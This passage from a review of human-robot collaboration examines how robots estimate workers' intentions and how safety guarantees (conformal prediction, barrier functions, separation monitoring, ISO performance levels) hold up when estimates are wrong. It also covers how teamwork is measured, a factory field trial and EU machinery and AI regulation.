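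Unlike hindsight optimization, the method also predicts how people will respond to the robot's choice of goal. In the game, 21 people collected an average of 17.1 diamonds together with this robot, 15.2 with one that only reacted to them and 18.9 with one that always took the nearest diamond. A robot that ignores people can apparently be easy to work around because its next move is obvious. Yet only 19% preferred the nearest-diamond robot, while 47% preferred the robot using this method, which sometimes led.

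Pandya and colleagues report that the game was free of collisions in 99.96% of time steps. They counted 13 collisions in 37,800 steps, which at ten steps a second is about one every five minutes.

### Prediction sets with a known error rate

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin to a prediction, based on how large past errors were. Suppose researchers have measured the errors of 99 predictions of a wrist's position and sorted them from smallest to largest. If the next prediction is made under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th of the old errors. If that old error was 12 cm, a sphere with a 12 cm radius around the next predicted position has at least a 90% chance of containing the wrist.

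For n past errors and an allowed failure rate α, the sphere's radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This works with any predictor, though a poor one produces large spheres. A failure rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 past errors.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to people near a robot arm. From two seconds of camera images, a network predicts the positions of 13 body joints over the next 0.4 seconds and its uncertainty about each. The researchers divide each past error by the predicted uncertainty before sorting, so the spheres grow when the view is poor. They set the allowed failure rate at 0.01% for each joint and moment.

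A safety program then checks every short movement of the arm together with the braking that would follow it. If a person could reach the arm before it stopped, the robot instead continues with the last movement that passed the check and brakes to a full stop.

The researchers estimated the danger by placing the predictions that had failed on test recordings at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times. They compared several ways of predicting the space a person might occupy.

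| Method | Median volume | Dangerous failures | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume body parts move at up to 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, covering the whole movement at once | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

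The separate conformal spheres are 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case ones, so the arm can work much closer to a person. They also keep dangerous failures just below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for the reliability level commonly targeted in collaborative applications. Most of the space saved is lost if the guarantee must cover the whole movement. Without calibration, the failure rate is about 17,000 times higher, so a safety margin can't be based on a network's uncalibrated estimate of its own uncertainty.

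The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the new error could just as well have been one of the old ones. Thumm and colleagues calibrated the spheres on half of one person's recordings and tested them on one other person. The spheres missed a joint 1.6 times in 10,000, compared with the intended rate of 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the two people moved differently. The researchers also removed test movements faster than 2 m/s and assumed that exactly one person is always present. A monitor detects unfamiliar poses and replaces them with earlier predictions, but the guarantee does not cover these replacements.

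The hourly figure also assumes that the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk rises in proportion, a worker who spent half of each hour there would face about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, well over the limit. Work at an assembly bench is closer to this case. Thumm and colleagues say that meeting the limit is necessary but not sufficient for certification, because their system has a single channel with no backup hardware. The system also takes about 66 milliseconds to process each image, while the camera delivers one every 40 milliseconds.

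People near a robot may not move as they did in the recordings. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain that a new robot plan changes how people move, so a guarantee based on old data no longer holds. Their program simulates how a crowd would react to the plan, recalculates the margins and plans again, repeating this several times. They tested it only in simulation, and its margins depend on how accurately it simulates people. At a bench, a robot arm could similarly make a worker flinch or reach around it in ways that nobody recorded.

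### Safety control beneath the estimate

A controller can keep the safeguard separate from the estimate by checking every command before it reaches the motors and changing any that would break a safety limit.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, built a system of this kind. An arm held a container while a person inserted 12 blocks through holes in its four sides. A small network recognised which block the person was reaching for, and the arm turned the matching side towards them. Underneath, a safety controller calculated an index from the distance D between the person and the robot:

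Φ = d² − D² − λ · (rate of change of D)

Here d is the safety margin, 0.35 m, and λ sets the weight given to speed. The situation counts as safe while Φ is zero or less. If a planned command would make Φ positive at the next step, the controller replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the person is 0.40 m away. If the gap is closing at 0.2 m/s, Φ is about −0.02 and the arm continues. At 0.5 m/s, Φ is about +0.01, so the controller intervenes although the person is still outside the margin.

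In one test, a participant reached for a block while the arm was still bringing the container round. The network had recognised the intention correctly, but the arm was in the way. The controller stopped the arm, moved it sideways and let it continue once the person had the block.

Five people completed the task in 66.3 seconds on average, compared with 77.8 when they commanded the robot themselves. Two of the five had also supplied the training data. The researchers report no collisions and describe safety as guaranteed. However, they exempted the right hand and forearm from the safety margin because the task brings them close to the robot, so the guarantee does not cover the part of the body most likely to be hit. The formal safety condition also applies to the expected distance, and an average of 0.35 m can include much smaller distances.

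### A barrier for separation monitoring

A *control barrier function*, h, is positive while a system is safe and zero at the limit. The controller has to choose commands that satisfy

rate of change of h + γh ≥ 0

The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly h may fall. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 9.65 in its main controller. With that value, h may fall at up to 97 cm/s when it is 10 cm, at about 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm, and not at all when it is zero. Under this rule, a system that starts safe stays safe as long as the model is correct and the robot can carry out the required command.

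Parma and colleagues use h to enforce speed and separation monitoring. Their program calculates what would happen if the robot began stopping now, with 0.15 seconds of reaction time followed by braking at 2.5 m/s². It assumes the person's acceleration stays constant and finds the smallest gap between the person and the robot during the stop. The value of h is that gap minus 0.25 m.

For example, a robot might be moving at 0.5 m/s towards a person one metre away, who is approaching at 0.8 m/s but slowing by 2 m/s every second. The smallest predicted gap is 0.72 m, so h is 47 cm. A standard calculation that assumes a steady walking speed of 1.6 m/s would give a gap of 0.32 m, with only about 6 cm to spare.

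The researchers compared three controllers in simulations of 15,000 seconds, using the same recording of a person's movements each time.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average speed, relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard separation monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% | – |
| Barrier function, slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

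The controller that stayed near the path completed 19 times as many laps as standard monitoring. Parma and colleagues do not report how often each controller broke the separation limit, so some of the gain may come from accepting smaller gaps. The person's motion was also a recording, so it could not change in response to the robot.

In tests with a real arm, h became negative, sometimes while the arm was still moving towards the person. The researchers explain that the person had moved too fast for the arm to reverse in time, and they suggest a margin larger than 0.25 m. They still conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the mathematics assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant, which it doesn't when someone suddenly reaches for something.

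A robot can keep clear of people without estimating their intentions. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) steer robot arms with simulated springs and dampers that pull the gripper towards its target and push it away from hands. In trials with five people, the smallest distance between hand and gripper averaged 21.8 cm. They calculate the required separation by assuming that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s, half the usual walking speed. A robot like this can move away from a hand, but it can't choose a different part in advance because it doesn't predict where the hand is going.

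### Which guarantees survive a wrong guess

| Guarantee | Holds if the intention estimate is wrong? | What can still break it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation based on worst-case human speed | Yes | Faulty sensors, slow brakes, a person faster than assumed |
| Force and pressure limits | Yes | A different tool or an unexpected body part |
| Safety index or barrier function | Yes, if it uses only measured movement | Sudden acceleration, exempted body parts |
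| Conformal spheres around predicted joints | Yes, if people move as in the calibration data | New people, new tasks, reactions to the robot |
| Collision probability from a goal model | Only in part | Several readings may pass before the prediction widens |
| Limited rate of wrong actions | Yes, but only as an average over many cases | Situations unlike the calibration data |
| Time saved by acting early | No | Any wrong guess |

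These answers assume that the intention estimate can't change the safety limits. If the robot lifts the separation limit when it infers that the worker wants contact, the safety guarantee is only as reliable as that inference. Liu and colleagues avoided relying on the inference by exempting the right hand from the limit in advance, but the exemption also applied when the hand was near the robot for some other reason. A worker could instead lift the limit with a switch, as long as force limits still protected them if they pressed it by mistake.

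## Does intention estimation improve the work, and how is that measured?

Researchers test whether estimating intention improves the work by measuring the estimate itself, the timing of the teamwork, physical safety and people's experience. A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built towers of toy bricks. They were slower with a robot's help, but 17 of them preferred having it.

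### What frame accuracy hides

Researchers often report accuracy as the share of frames a program gets right, as in the connector trials, but programs with the same share can behave very differently. At 30 frames a second, a connector trial of 167 seconds contains about 5,000 frames, so a program that is right in 95% of them is wrong in about 250, or for about 8 seconds in all.

The table shows four ways those errors could occur, assuming that the arm starts to approach once the program has detected a wish for contact for half a second and keeps approaching until the error ends.

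| The 250 wrong frames | Unwanted approaches | Length of each approach |
|---|---|---|
| 250 separate false detections of one frame | 0 | – |
| Ten false detections of 25 frames | 10 | 0.3 s |
| One false detection of 250 frames | 1 | 7.8 s |
| Every real request for contact missed | 0 | – |

At 0.2 m/s, the arm moves about 7 cm in a 0.3-second approach and about 1.6 m in a 7.8-second one, which is more than enough to cross a bench. Frame accuracy is 95% in all four cases, including the last, in which the arm never approaches anyone by mistake but also never helps with a repair.

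Counting events gives a clearer picture, provided the count separates the types of error, because an uninvited approach, a missed request and a mix-up between two connectors have different consequences. A robot can also give the right help too early. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this error in a vision-language-action model that outputs 16 movements at a time. Some sequences in its training data begin while the person is still busy and end with a handover, so the model can learn to start a handover before the person is ready.

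In one test, the partner sat still for five minutes while the arm held an object ready. When the arm carried out 12 movements before using a new camera image, it made about seven premature handovers. Steering the network towards its usual waiting positions eliminated the premature handovers but slowed the average response to a real cue from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds. Measuring whether the robot picked the right tool would not have counted these handovers as errors, because the person was going to need that tool eventually.

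*Lead time* is how long before an event the estimate becomes correct and stays correct. Half a second may be enough to slow an arm down but not to fetch a tool. Averaging lead time over only the correct predictions leaves out the cases where the robot had no warning.

*Calibration*, the match between the program's probabilities and how often it is right, doesn't by itself make an estimate useful. If workers choose four connectors equally often, a program that always gives each one a 25% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the robot predict which connector a worker will choose next.

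### How well the partners' actions mesh

The simplest measure of teamwork is completion time. Researchers also measure *fluency*, or how well the partners coordinate their actions, by recording how long each partner is idle and how long both are active at once. *Functional delay* is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's action that depends on it.

For example, a worker takes 8 seconds to bring a part. The robot needs 4 seconds to fetch a tool and 2 seconds to use it. The robot can wait for the part before fetching a tool, or fetch one in advance. If it fetches the wrong tool, it needs 6 seconds to exchange it after the part arrives.

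| | Robot waits | Right tool early | Wrong tool early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 14 s | 10 s | 16 s |
| Worker idle | 43% | 20% | 50% |
| Robot idle | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| Both active | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| Functional delay | 4 s | 0 s | 6 s |

Of the three robots, the one that fetches the wrong tool is idle the least, because correcting a mistake counts as activity. It and the worker are also active at the same time for a larger share of the job than when the robot waits, although the job takes two seconds longer. Completion time ranks the three robots correctly here, but it doesn't measure product quality or the worker's effort.

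Idle time also depends on how researchers detect it. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines it as the total time the participant's hand is stationary. Under this definition, some of the most careful work on the connector bench would count as idle time, since people hold their hands nearly still while aligning a tight joint.

It isn't clear that these measures capture what people mean by smooth teamwork. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023), about 50 online participants rated each set of three videos of a person working with a real robot arm. Most ratings hardly changed with the timing. For example, cutting the person's idle time from 86% to 73% of the task did not make the team seem more fluent.

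The clearest effect was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when both partners were active 49% of the time rather than 28%. The time when neither was active fell too, so the videos can't show which change affected the ratings. The viewers were also only watching, and someone who has to wait for the arm might judge the delay differently.

### Being safe and feeling safe

Studies of physical safety usually report separation, protective stops or contact force. The smallest separation matters more than the average, which can hide a moment when the arm came too close. Protective stops become rarer when a robot plans better, but also when someone makes the protective zone smaller. Contact force and pressure show how hard the arm pressed or struck, but only if there was contact.

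Small studies provide little evidence about rare accidents. If something doesn't happen in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). In Pellegrinelli and colleagues' ribbon task, the hands never came within 8 cm of each other in 26 trials with hindsight optimization, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11% of trials. Researchers would need about 3,000 jobs without contact to show that it happens in fewer than one job in 1,000.

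Researchers mainly use questionnaires to measure people's experience of working with robots. In the NASA Task Load Index, for example, participants rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success. Scores from a few short trials may not predict how tired someone will be at the end of a shift. Ratings of trust and perceived safety record people's beliefs about the robot, which can be wrong.

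Xu and colleagues had 16 people assemble a radio with two versions of their robot. The first version used a new camera image after every four movements. The second used one after every 12 and was also steered to avoid premature handovers. The second version was faster and had fewer failures that required a reset, and 11 people preferred it. But it bumped people's hands eight times, compared with once for the first version. None of the questionnaires showed a significant difference between the versions, and nobody interviewed mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort.

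The bumps may have been too gentle to bother anyone, but the study did not report contact forces. An employer relying on the questionnaires would not have noticed an eightfold difference in contact. People can also feel less safe with a system they trust more. In the 2025 tracking study, they trusted the full system most but felt safer with simpler robots.

### Learning which tool comes next

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) tested anticipation in an on-screen factory simulation. A person brought the parts of a cart to a workbench, and a robot fetched the right tool and joined the parts. The reactive robot changed tools only after seeing the next part.

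The anticipatory robot counted how often each tool had been needed at each stage. It used these counts to compare the expected time of fetching a tool, putting one back, swapping tools or waiting, including the time lost if it chose wrong. In simulation with a perfectly consistent partner, the robot waited at one stage for the first four trials and, from the fifth trial on, fetched the welder in advance. When the partner brought the usual part only 70% of the time, the robot kept waiting for 12 trials.

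Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and each person built ten carts with one of the robots. The timing analysis covers 27 of the participants, and the ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, cover all 32.

| | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional delay per cart, all carts | 14.6 s | 10.4 s |
| Functional delay per cart, second half | 14.4 s | 6.8 s |
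| Person and robot both moving | 23% | 32% |
| "The robot contributed to the fluency" | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Robot seemed committed to the team's success | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Each person's fastest cart took significantly less time with the anticipatory robot. The average cart and the last cart also took less time, but the differences were not significant, and people waited about as long with either robot. Comparing fastest carts favours a robot with more variable results, so the average is a better guide to output.

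Hoffman and Breazeal suspect that ten carts were too few. Some participants noticed that the robot was changing and tried new orders to see what it would do, which slowed its learning. In a pilot with one experienced, consistent partner, the time per cart settled at about 22 seconds with anticipation and 27 without.

The ratings improved more clearly than the output. Some people who worked with the reactive robot complained, without prompting, that it failed to predict their actions. Hoffman and Breazeal's follow-up, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, used a different method of anticipation and did find a significant gain in efficiency. People also credited the anticipatory robot with more human qualities but blamed themselves more, which could be a drawback for someone who works with it every day.

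### A guess that is wrong a quarter of the time

The 2016 on-screen experiment by Liu and colleagues is the largest of these comparisons, with 196 people recruited online. While each person's figure travelled to the task they had clicked on, a virtual robot chose another. Some tasks needed both partners at once. Everyone worked with three robots over 45 trials:

- The *fixed* robot kept to its initial plan unless the plan became impossible.
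- The *reactive* robot made a new plan each time the person finished a task.
- The *predictive* robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot received the person's goal at the moment of the click. For the others, it inferred the goal from the figure's curved path and was wrong 27% of the time.

| | Time saved per trial | Change in rating (7-point scale) |
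|---|---|---|
| Reactive instead of fixed | 0.52 s | +0.72 |
| Predictive with inferred goal, instead of reactive | 0.47 s | +0.91 |
| Predictive with known goal, instead of reactive | 0.69 s | +1.44 |

The fallible robot saved about two-thirds as much time as a robot with perfect knowledge. It competed with the person for the same task 8.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the reactive robot. An estimate can therefore be useful without being right nearly all the time, at least when the robot keeps revising it and mistakes have minor consequences.

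Mistakes had unusually minor consequences in this experiment, because a cartoon robot that set off for the wrong task only had to turn round. It couldn't block anyone's reach, trigger a protective stop or hit a hand. The timer stopped while people decided what to do next. The researchers also selected layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, so the average saving may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

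Telling the robot the goal also worked better than letting it infer the goal. The robot with perfect knowledge learned the goal from the person's click, much as it would from a button press, and finished 0.34 seconds sooner than the robot that inferred it. The click took no extra effort, since participants had to make it anyway to move their own figure. At a real workbench, signalling would take some time and attention, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would outweigh the 0.34 seconds saved.

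### Arms that plan around people

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared a robot that adapted its path to the person with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished 5.57% faster, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. The two moved at the same time 19.9% more, and the robot was idle 17.3% less and the person 2.96% less. People also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot.

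The work took less time even though the robot's detours were longer than the shortest path, probably because a robot that keeps out of the person's way has to stop or wait less. But the shortest-path robot is a weak baseline, since it ignores the person when planning its path. A robot that steered away from the person's current position might have achieved much of the same benefit without predicting anything.

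Human-aware motion does not always save time. Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) had 18 people work beside a robot arm on separate tasks in an overlapping space. A method that balanced several objectives took longer than the methods it was compared with, one of which also took the shortest path.

Basei, Lamon and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline in *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation*. Ten people assembled blocks while an arm picked up and placed objects in the same area. One version of the arm planned around the person's present position, and the other also used a neural network's forecast of the person's movement over the next second. Both versions slowed near the person and stopped when too close, following ISO's guidance.

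In five minutes, the arm averaged 15.5 tasks with the forecast and 12.7 without it, an increase of 22%. With the forecast, it had to stop and replan 0.20 times per task instead of 0.41. This is good evidence that prediction can improve a reactive robot with sensible safeguards, although Basei and colleagues describe it as preliminary. They advised participants to avoid moving in front of the robot, which is hard to do at a small shared bench. They reported the arm's output but not how much the people assembled. Because the network predicted motion rather than goals, the result does not show that inferring a goal would help further.

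### Help before anyone asks

In Arreghini and colleagues' experiment, people had 30 seconds to study the colours of a seven-layer tower, then built it from memory. For each layer, one brick was on the far side of the table. The experiment compared three conditions: working alone, working with a small mobile robot that helped when asked aloud, and working with one that brought the distant brick and pointed out errors without being asked.

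People worked fastest alone, because with the robot they had to wait for its movements and feedback. Times did not differ significantly between help given unasked and help given on request, but 12 of the 18 people preferred the robot to help unasked, five preferred to ask and one preferred to work alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated the physical demand at 3.2 when working alone and about 1.6 with either form of help.

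In this comparison, a hidden operator controlled the robot, so the help did not depend on a fallible program, yet it still saved no time over a spoken request. Participants did rate the task as slightly easier, at 6.8 out of 7 instead of 6.3. But the robot was slow compared with the reach it replaced, and the operator only followed a simple rule, fetching the distant brick after the person placed the first one of a new layer. Each form of help also came with its own colour pattern, the same for every participant, so a harder pattern could explain part of any difference.

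Whether people want to control when a robot helps probably depends on the task. Arreghini and colleagues built on a 2017 experiment by Baraglia and others, in which people collaborated best with a proactive robot, but most preferred to decide when it stepped in. The task in the 2017 experiment did not require memorising a pattern or standing up for parts. People may be happier to give up control when the help spares them more effort.

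More initiative doesn't necessarily help with conversation either. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), 28 pairs of people tried to solve escape-room puzzles with a humanoid robot that either answered when someone said its name or joined in continuously. Thirteen of 14 pairs succeeded with the first version and ten of 14 with the second. The paper reports a p-value of 0.077 for this difference, which matches the result of counting each pair twice. Counting each pair once gives about 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

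### Small groups and short sessions

Most of these studies could reliably detect only large effects. With 13 or 14 people in each group, as in Hoffman and Breazeal's experiment, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. It would need about 64 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Their non-significant result for average time therefore doesn't show that anticipation had no effect.

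Experiments in which each person tries every robot need fewer participants, because they compare each person's results across robots. However, practice and tiredness affect people's results with the later robots, so researchers have to vary the order. Researchers also tend to test many outcomes at once. Xu and colleagues, who describe their study as exploratory, did not correct for the number of tests, so the difference they found in hand bumps needs to be replicated.

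Most participants came from universities or online recruitment platforms, and few if any did assembly work for a living. Experienced workers might move more consistently, which would help a robot predict them, but they might also have less patience with a robot arm that slows them down. Short sessions could bias the results either way, because a robot that learns habits needs time to improve, while a helpful robot may become less appealing once the novelty fades. Basei and colleagues' sessions lasted five minutes, and Liu and colleagues' whole experiment took about 15.

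### A pedal, a spoken request or a good reactive robot

To measure the benefit of estimating intention, researchers have to compare two systems that differ only in the estimate. Both should have the same arm, speed limits, safeguards and choice of behaviours. The system without the estimate should also be one that a sensible engineer might install. If the robot's task depends on what the worker wants, that could be a system in which the worker uses a pedal, a button or a spoken command. A reactive robot with good separation monitoring is the right comparison when the robot only has to keep out of the way.

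| Study | Baseline | Could people tell the robot what they wanted? | Reactive robot with separation limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007 | Waits to see each part | No | Reactive, but only on a screen |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | Fixed or reactive plan | In effect, through the click | Reactive, but only on a screen |
| Lasota and Shah | Shortest path | No | No |
| Basei and colleagues | Plans around the present position | No | Yes |
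| Arreghini and colleagues | Working alone, or spoken requests | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Only avoids people, or only follows their hand | No | No |

None of these studies used a real arm to compare a program that infers intention with both alternatives. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, inferring what people wanted was slower than letting them tell the robot. In Arreghini and colleagues' experiment, unprompted help was no faster than help on request.

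A screen that assigns steps can be a poor baseline for testing intention estimation if it takes away the worker's freedom. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* compared two conditions in a puzzle task. In one, a screen assigned steps to both the person and the robot. In the other, people worked as they liked and the robot adapted. If people prefer the second condition, they may prefer it because they dislike having their steps assigned. An experimenter also manually identified the person's activity, so the comparison can't show how well an automatic estimate would work.

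The connector trials give a rough idea of how much time a pedal might save. In the 2025 trials of the full system, those with at least one mistaken approach took about 26 seconds longer on average than the rest, with almost the same number of repairs. The mistakes may not explain the whole difference, since a longer trial also gives the robot more chances to make one. But pressing a pedal before each repair would take only a few seconds per trial.

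## What keeps intention estimation out of factory safety systems?

Engineers can also calculate how often a pedal will fail. Safety standards require such a figure for control systems that protect people, and nobody has one for a program that infers what a worker wants.

### How rarely a safeguard may fail

A *dangerous failure* leaves a safeguard unable to do its job, as when a laser scanner no longer detects people. A scanner that stops the arm for no reason has failed safely. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five *performance levels* by the average rate of dangerous failures.

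| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | Below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | Below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | Below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | Below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of the robot standard set level d as the general requirement for all robots. The 2025 edition accepts level b for a new class of small robots, whose arms weigh up to 10 kg, move at up to 250 mm/s and exert up to 50 N. The Franka Emika arm in the copper-ring test weighs about 18 kg, so it would still need level d.

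Engineers calculate a safeguard's rate of dangerous failures because testing one for a million hours is impractical. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Engineers start with how often each component fails, then account for backup channels, the share of failures the system detects by itself, and causes that could disable both channels at once. In the paper's reference example, a Siemens emergency stop, the button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the controller 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45. The total of about 7.4 per billion hours easily meets level e.

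This calculation doesn't work for an intention estimate. A backup channel helps only if it fails at different times from the first. In one check on the Siemens figures, engineers assume that 10% of failures affect both channels. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, these shared failures alone use up the whole allowance for level d. Two copies of the same filter, tracking the same hand, would share nearly all their errors, so the second would add almost no protection.

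Self-checking is just as hard. A controller can test whether a switch has opened, but it can't compare an estimated intention with the real one, because the real one is unknown.

### What 2.6 hours of trials can show

The 57 valid trials of the full connector system in 2025 averaged 167 seconds each, for a total of about 2.6 hours. Even if nothing harmful happened in that time, the true rate could be as high as 1.1 harmful events per hour (3 ÷ 2.64, with 95% confidence). Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show a rate that low by testing alone, researchers would need three million hours without an event, or 1,500 robots each working 2,000 hours.

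The two rates measure different things, though. A dangerous failure is a loss of protection, which may hurt nobody if a technician repairs it before anyone comes near, while a harmful event happens to a person and can occur when every component works as designed. When the connector robot made its 49 unwanted approaches, no part was broken and its program ran as designed, but the estimate was wrong. A failure rate calculated from the robot's components would not include these errors.

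The comparison does show that a few hours of successful trials can't replace the missing calculation. The unwanted approaches occurred about 18.5 times per hour. If one in 1,000 of them endangered someone, and the estimate were the only protection, there would be one dangerous error about every 54 hours. In the study, the arm's low speed also protected people.

### A trial in two working factories

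In November 2026, Bajrami and colleagues reported a field trial of a system that recognises what people near a robot are doing. They installed a depth camera in working robot cells at two companies. Software located each person's joints and position, then labelled the activity as directed at the cell or as unrelated traffic. This distinction is much coarser than the one between two connectors, but it is enough to count the stops that passers-by cause.

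The camera recorded several shifts. The program then replayed the recorded movements against different sizes of protective zone and counted how many stops each would have caused. It recommended the zone with the smallest total loss:

loss = c_s · λ + c_p · (1 − v/v₀)

Here λ is the rate of stops, c_s the time lost per stop, v the highest speed the zone allows, v₀ the robot's normal speed, and c_p the penalty for running slower. Suppose the robot loses 10 seconds per stop and 12 seconds per hour for each 1% reduction in speed. All the numbers here are invented.

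| Zone | Stops per hour | Speed allowed | Lost to stops | Lost to lower speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30 | 100% | 300 s | 0 s | 300 s |
| Medium | 12 | 90% | 120 s | 120 s | 240 s |
| Small | 5 | 75% | 50 s | 300 s | 350 s |

In both cells, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered large parts of the zone. According to the program, the protective distance for one cell could fall by about 18%, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and still meet the separation requirement.

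Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells during the test period. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the new zones, because Bajrami and colleagues describe no control cell or baseline period and don't make clear whether either company used the proposed zone. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private. The researchers call their figures indicative, which seems right for two cells.

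The camera had no connection to the robot's controls. Its output was advice to a safety engineer, who would review it and put any new zone through the usual acceptance tests. A recognition error could make the advice worse but could not stop the laser scanner from working. The companies would not have allowed the camera into their cells without this separation.

Even on these terms, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any more test customers. Companies were unsure about data protection. The two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

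Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators that suggests this reluctance is common. *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (2025), a study by Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus from the same research programme, found that 75% of respondents thought safety standards limited what cobots could achieve. Of the implementation problems they reported, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment. While 66% expected safety-relevant data to help with that assessment, only 32% thought it worth using to reassess a cell already in operation.

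Bajrami and colleagues conclude that their method would be most useful at the planning stage, before a company has an approved design to protect. But the method requires recordings of people around the working cell, which a planner would not yet have. The planner would have to guess or use recordings from another cell, and the researchers found that traffic differed noticeably even between similar cells.

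Many in industry still want better technology. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025) reports a survey of 203 industry experts across Europe. Among those with experience of risk assessment, 53% considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences, and 54% of those who answered a question on AI saw high potential in predicting human actions. Some experts also wanted assessments to focus on what people are likely to do rather than on theoretical scenarios. Few of them can have used this technology, but their answers show that a lack of interest isn't what keeps it out of factories.

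### Two European laws, one of them postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026).

The regulation has a special category for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an independent body must assess these components. It is debatable whether the category covers a neural network that developers trained once and then left unchanged. The connector robot's filter, whose values the researchers set by hand, would probably fall outside the category even if it were used as a safeguard. It would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for safety control systems.

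The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of duties for AI in machine safety. In July 2026 the EU changed this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Act's full rules for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

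Until the machinery rules have their own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can follow standards adopted under the AI Act, and authorities will presume that their products meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This offers little help for now, because only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

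The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only to assist users, optimise performance or automate work.

Software that only chooses which connector to press next would therefore not be a safety component. It would become one if its provider intended it to shorten the protective distance when it inferred that the worker would stay put. Software that decides whether to approach a worker's hand is harder to classify, because it is meant to assist, but an error brings the arm to someone who doesn't want it there. The classification may depend largely on how the provider describes the product, although the description doesn't change the hazard.

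### A safety camera is also a workplace monitor

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, but a robot that estimates intention has to track a person's hands, and sometimes their eyes, for as long as they work. An employer could use the same data to work out how long each worker spends on a connector, how often they correct a mistake and how long they are away from the bench. A model that learns one person's habits is more useful to the robot, but it is also a profile of that person.

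Bajrami and colleagues plan to add posture scores to their camera system, along with gaze tracking as an indicator of attention. Posture scores could help prevent back injuries. But a record of where workers look all day could easily end up in a performance review. Workers who expect this may start to move and look around differently, which would make the robot's estimates worse.

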